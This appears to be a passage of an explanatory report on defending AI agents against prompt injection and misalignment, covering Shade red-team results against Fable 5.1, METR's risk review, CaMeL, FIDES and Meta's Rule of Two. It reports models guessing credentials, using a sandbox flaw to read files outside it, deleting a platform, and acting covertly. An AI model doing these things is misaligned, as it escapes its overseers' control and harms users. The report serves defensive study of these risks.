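Fixed attacks are easier to resist than those of an attacker that learns, so for coding work Anthropic also uses Shade, a Gray Swan system that trains an automated attacker. The attacker practises on 40 scenarios, then gets 200 attempts at each of them. An earlier version succeeded in 31 scenarios against Fable 5.1 without extra safeguards. A stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks, succeeded in 38 scenarios and in 56.87% of its attempts.

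Anthropic describes this as a highly permissive test. Real attackers rarely know the exact task in advance, and 200 attempts would give the target many chances to notice the attack. The 57% is therefore a poor estimate of everyday risk, but it shows that the 0.1% on the fixed benchmark is far from a worst case.

All of the stronger attacker's successes came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When a classifier flags a request as possibly involving hacking, Opus 4.8 answers it instead of Fable 5.1. About 64% of the requests in this test went to Opus 4.8. None of the attacks succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Part of this difference may be due to selection, since the classifier could have diverted the most aggressive attacks to Opus 4.8. Even so, a safeguard against helping hackers seems to have made prompt injection easier, and Anthropic is working on how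 its classifiers interact.

Results in a browser were much better. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in Cowork with 110 scenarios and ten attempts at each. Attacks succeeded in ten scenarios without extra safeguards and in none with auto mode. Red teamers had developed these attacks against Opus 4.7, so the test does not measure how well they could attack Fable 5.1 after studying it with auto mode on.

Training can also introduce faults. Some of the practice tasks for the model behind Fable 5.1 accidentally rewarded it for guessing credentials, and the behaviour spread to other computer tasks. Anthropic removed those tasks from later training runs. In Anthropic's automated tests, the model showed slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than Opus 5, though less than its direct predecessor. A developer who upgrades therefore can't assume every kind of bad behaviour has become rarer.

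An external tester found that the new model had used a sandbox flaw to read files outside the sandbox, and then that Fable 5 had used the same flaw earlier. Further training might make such behaviour less common, but fixing the flaw would stop every model from using it.

### Why METR judged the risk to be low

Unlike prompt injection, misalignment, in which a model acts against the intentions of its developers and users, doesn't require an attacker. Anthropic judged in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. In METR's October review, Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

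They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR reports that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the conclusions did not change.

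An argument that rests on limited capabilities weakens as models become more capable. The first claim in Anthropic's risk assessment is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without detection. Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, was already among the best models Anthropic had tested at completing side tasks unnoticed. By then, the company had raised its risk estimate from "very low" to "low" because the July incidents had made it less certain. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the writer Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the risk was still low for the November model.

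Progress is also hard to measure. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI risk researcher Cotra (2026) points out that companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them. A limit on file access avoids this problem, since anyone can check whether it blocks a forbidden file. But limited capabilities help containment too, since a weaker model would probably not have found the previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's package service.

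### How CaMeL separates the plan from untrusted text

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, changes the agent's design and leaves the model unchanged. It splits the work between two models and uses ordinary software to enforce the rules between them. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes one model as a blind planner that never sees the results of tool calls. The other model reads unsafe material but makes no decisions.

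Suppose the consultant asks her assistant to send her latest invoice to the address in a client's email.

1. The planner receives her request and a list of tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language, which finds the email, extracts an address, finds the invoice and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program one line at a time and fetches the email.
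3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools, so if the email also asks for every contract on the laptop, the model has no means of sending them. The planner never sees the hostile text and can't add a new step because of it.
4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its origin and with who may receive it. The address carries a label showing that it came from an email, and the invoice one showing that it came from the consultant's private files.
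5. Before the program sends anything, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy. The policy might allow the invoice to go to an address in her contacts, but refuse any other address or ask her first.

The separation in the first three steps stops attacks on the control flow, in which hostile text gives the agent a different task. An attacker can also corrupt the data without changing the task, and only the labels and the policy can catch that. In this example, a forged email could supply the attacker's address, and the program would follow its plan but send the invoice to the wrong person.

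*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent with permission to send email, which can be tricked by an injected instruction into sending out sensitive data in a plausible message. CaMeL checks where the data in each call came from, so it can allow one email and block another through the same mail server, which a sandbox could not easily do. It also works with a model whose internals the developer can't inspect or change.

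CaMeL's guarantee holds only if the policy is right, the interpreter enforces it without bugs, and the request is trustworthy. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the employee pasted the attacker's instructions into the prompt, and a planner would have built its program around them. CaMeL also doesn't ensure that the content is true. If a supplier's email gives a false price, the consultant can still receive a summary with the wrong figure.

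CaMeL also makes an agent less flexible. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that, with its security guarantees in force, it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that handle untrusted data, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. The loss is probably greater in work that is hard to plan in advance. The developer's agent, for instance, has to read an error message before it can select which file to change, and the message may include text from a stranger's code library.

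### Designs that followed CaMeL

*Operationalizing CaMeL*, a later paper, keeps the separation but argues for replacing Python with a stricter language, because Python features such as dynamic typing make it hard to prove before a program runs where its data will go. Some earlier research languages check information flow in advance. A language like these would strengthen the guarantee, but developers would have to learn it.

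Microsoft developed FIDES, a related design that also controls how information flows through an agent. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, it is meant to prevent indirect prompt injection deterministically, using fixed rules that don't depend on a model's judgement. The *Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* paper borrowed only CaMeL's division of roles, for a monitor in which one model reads the untrusted content and another gives the verdict. This monitor can still make mistakes because it watches the agent without restricting it.

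Many developers could imitate the separation with little work by giving untrusted pages to a sub-agent that returns structured facts. Anthropic sees some value in this but warns that if the main agent trusts the sub-agent's answer more than it would trust the page, an attacker who controls the page gains that extra trust. In CaMeL, data keeps its untrusted label after the quarantined model has processed it, and an imitation without labels loses much of the protection.

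### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler design rule, which limits the access that an agent can combine in one session. It concerns three properties:

- The agent can process untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

Under Meta's rule, an agent working on its own should have at most two of the three properties. If a task needs all three, a person must approve it or there must be some other reliable check. The rule builds on a similar policy for Google's Chromium browser and on Willison's "lethal trifecta", his name for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

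An email assistant normally has all three properties, and Meta suggests three ways to remove one of them. The assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, work in a test environment without real data, or have a person check any draft addressed to an untrusted recipient before it is sent. The consultant would probably prefer the last option, because the assistant could still read and sort mail automatically.

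The same reasoning leads to different limits for other agents. Meta's example travel assistant asks before every booking and doesn't open web addresses it has put together itself. A research assistant can visit any site, but its browser starts without the user's logins. A coding agent that changes production systems reads only material from approved authors.

An agent's access can also change partway through a session. The agent might search the open web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens private files. Hostile text from the web may still distort its conclusions, but the agent can no longer send the files to anyone.

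The Rule of Two is much easier to apply than CaMeL, since a developer can check the three properties without writing a new interpreter. It is also much coarser, because any change or outside message counts, whether it is a harmless calendar entry or a bank transfer.

Meta says that the rule does not cover agents' own mistakes or excessive permissions. For example, Grigorev's coding agent deleted his platform with no hostile text involved. Even an agent with production access and the power to make changes can satisfy the rule. The rule also relies on people when a task needs all three properties, and Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly. Meta expects the rule to be especially hard to apply to background agents, because nobody may be present to approve an action. OpenAI's Dots are background agents.

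### A worked example with 1,000 targets

A hypothetical calculation shows what happens when a company combines training, an automatic reviewer and a boundary. Suppose attackers target 1,000 agents and can make many attempts against each. If attacks succeed against 5.5% of the models, the middle of the range for Opus 4.7, then 55 agents try to send out private data. If the reviewer misses 5.7% of those attempts, its measured rate on synthetic data leaks, about three get through:

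1,000 × 0.055 × 0.057 ≈ 3.1

With the reviewer's 17% miss rate on real overeager actions, the same calculation leaves about nine.

Both results assume that the agent and the reviewer fail independently. But both are Claude models, and the 55 attacks that reach the reviewer have already worked on the agent. A request that looks like routine setup work could mislead both. If the reviewer missed every attack that had fooled the agent, all 55 would get through.

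Anthropic's September tests support this concern. Its prompt-injection probes, which scan tool results, cut the stronger Shade attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, leaving about 23% of the original rate. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the same kind of check cut it only from 19.47% to 15.76%, leaving about 81%. A layer's error rate with one model therefore does not reliably predict its error rate with another. One possible reason for the difference is that the attacks that beat Sonnet 5 were subtler and also harder for the probes to detect.

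The 1,000 targets may also fail together. If they all use the same code library and an attacker poisons it, a single prompt could work against hundreds of them. The average of three would then combine long periods with no thefts and occasional days with many.

A boundary instead limits what the attacker gains from each compromised agent. If the three compromised agents hold their companies' cloud keys, the attacker gains three cloud accounts. If each agent holds no keys and can reach only one project folder, the attacker gains at most the contents of three folders. If the reviewer fails completely, that rises to 55 folders, but the attacker still has no cloud account.

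This cap holds only while the boundary holds. If all 1,000 agents run in the same sandbox, a flaw in it may expose them all at once. The folders could also be sent out through an approved address that accepts uploads. The limits on a narrow credential would still apply.

### Comparing the options

Except for the patches, the times in this table are rough estimates.

| Option | Time to deploy | Faults covered | Dependence on users | Lost usefulness | Remaining risk |
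| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code patch | 13 to 61 days in the six coding-agent cases | A known fault, and sometimes others with the same cause | Someone has to install it, unless updates are automatic | Usually none | Similar faults elsewhere in the code |
| Training | Weeks to months, often with the next model | Many kinds of bad behaviour, including some that nobody has listed | Low | Some refusals of harmless requests | Rare failures, which become likelier under repeated attack |
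| CaMeL or a similar redesign | Months, because developers have to rebuild the agent and write policies | Hostile text that changes the task or misdirects data | Moderate, if users approve exceptions | Tasks that are hard to plan in advance | False content, bad policies and hostile requests |
| Rule of Two | Days for a simple agent, longer for one with many tools | The worst results of prompt injection | High where a person has to approve the third property | Unattended work that needs all three properties | Agents' own mistakes and careless approvals |
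| Automatic reviewer | Minutes, if the product includes one | Harmful actions that the reviewer recognises | Moderate, because it needs clear instructions | Occasional mistaken blocks | Harmful actions that it misses |
| Sandbox or narrower credentials | Minutes to days | Harm beyond the boundary, whatever its cause | High if the user has to set it up | Tasks that need the blocked access | Flaws in the boundary, and harm within the permitted access |
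| Turning a feature off | Minutes | Every fault that needs the feature | High if the feature is on by default | The whole feature | Other routes to the same harm |

Training covers the widest range of behaviour and requires the least effort from users, so it improves everyday work the most, but it gives the weakest assurance against a determined attacker. Hiding the cloud keys today would barely inconvenience the developer with the failing test, and it does not depend on the next model being better. A boundary would inconvenience the consultant much more, because her assistant needs her email to be useful. A design that tracks where her data may go would suit her better, if a vendor built one that she could use without writing policies herself.

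### Whether containment delays repair or buys time for it

Containment can reduce the pressure on a vendor to repair an agent. A failure inside a good sandbox harms nobody and gets no publicity, so the vendor can put off fixing the cause. Temporary precautions can have the same effect, and Anthropic's early advice to Cowork users to be careful may have been an example.

A stronger objection concerns future models. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report that the AI safety community largely treated the July break-ins as an alignment crisis. On that view, alignment will become harder as agents learn to reason covertly. If so, better sandboxes would postpone the problem while the agents inside them became more capable. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves look for a middle ground between this community and cybersecurity specialists.

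One argument for containment is that repairs take longer. A developer can withdraw a credential the same day, while better training may only arrive with a new model months later. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, so a developer who waits for a complete repair could wait indefinitely. Meta presents the Rule of Two as a limit to use until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. It continues to work on other protections.

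Anthropic has also temporarily used the strictest form of containment, which is keeping a model from the public. In April 2026 it judged the possible damage from Claude Mythos Preview too great for a general release. It expected to release similar models more widely once defenders had strengthened critical systems and its safeguards had improved. By September, Fable 5.1 was available to everyone, with classifiers blocking much of the hacking work it could otherwise do. Because those classifiers restrict the model from outside, this is more an example of how a delay can lead to better safeguards than of a repair to the model.

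Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their training to work on safety after the 2026 incidents. This partly supports the critics, because the companies acted after containment had failed in public. But it is a poor reason to contain agents less, because the next warning would then come from a break-in that harms people. A vendor can get much of the same information from attempts that a boundary stops, provided it records them and investigates each one as a fault. If it only counts them as successes for the sandbox, it will probably delay the repair, as the critics say.
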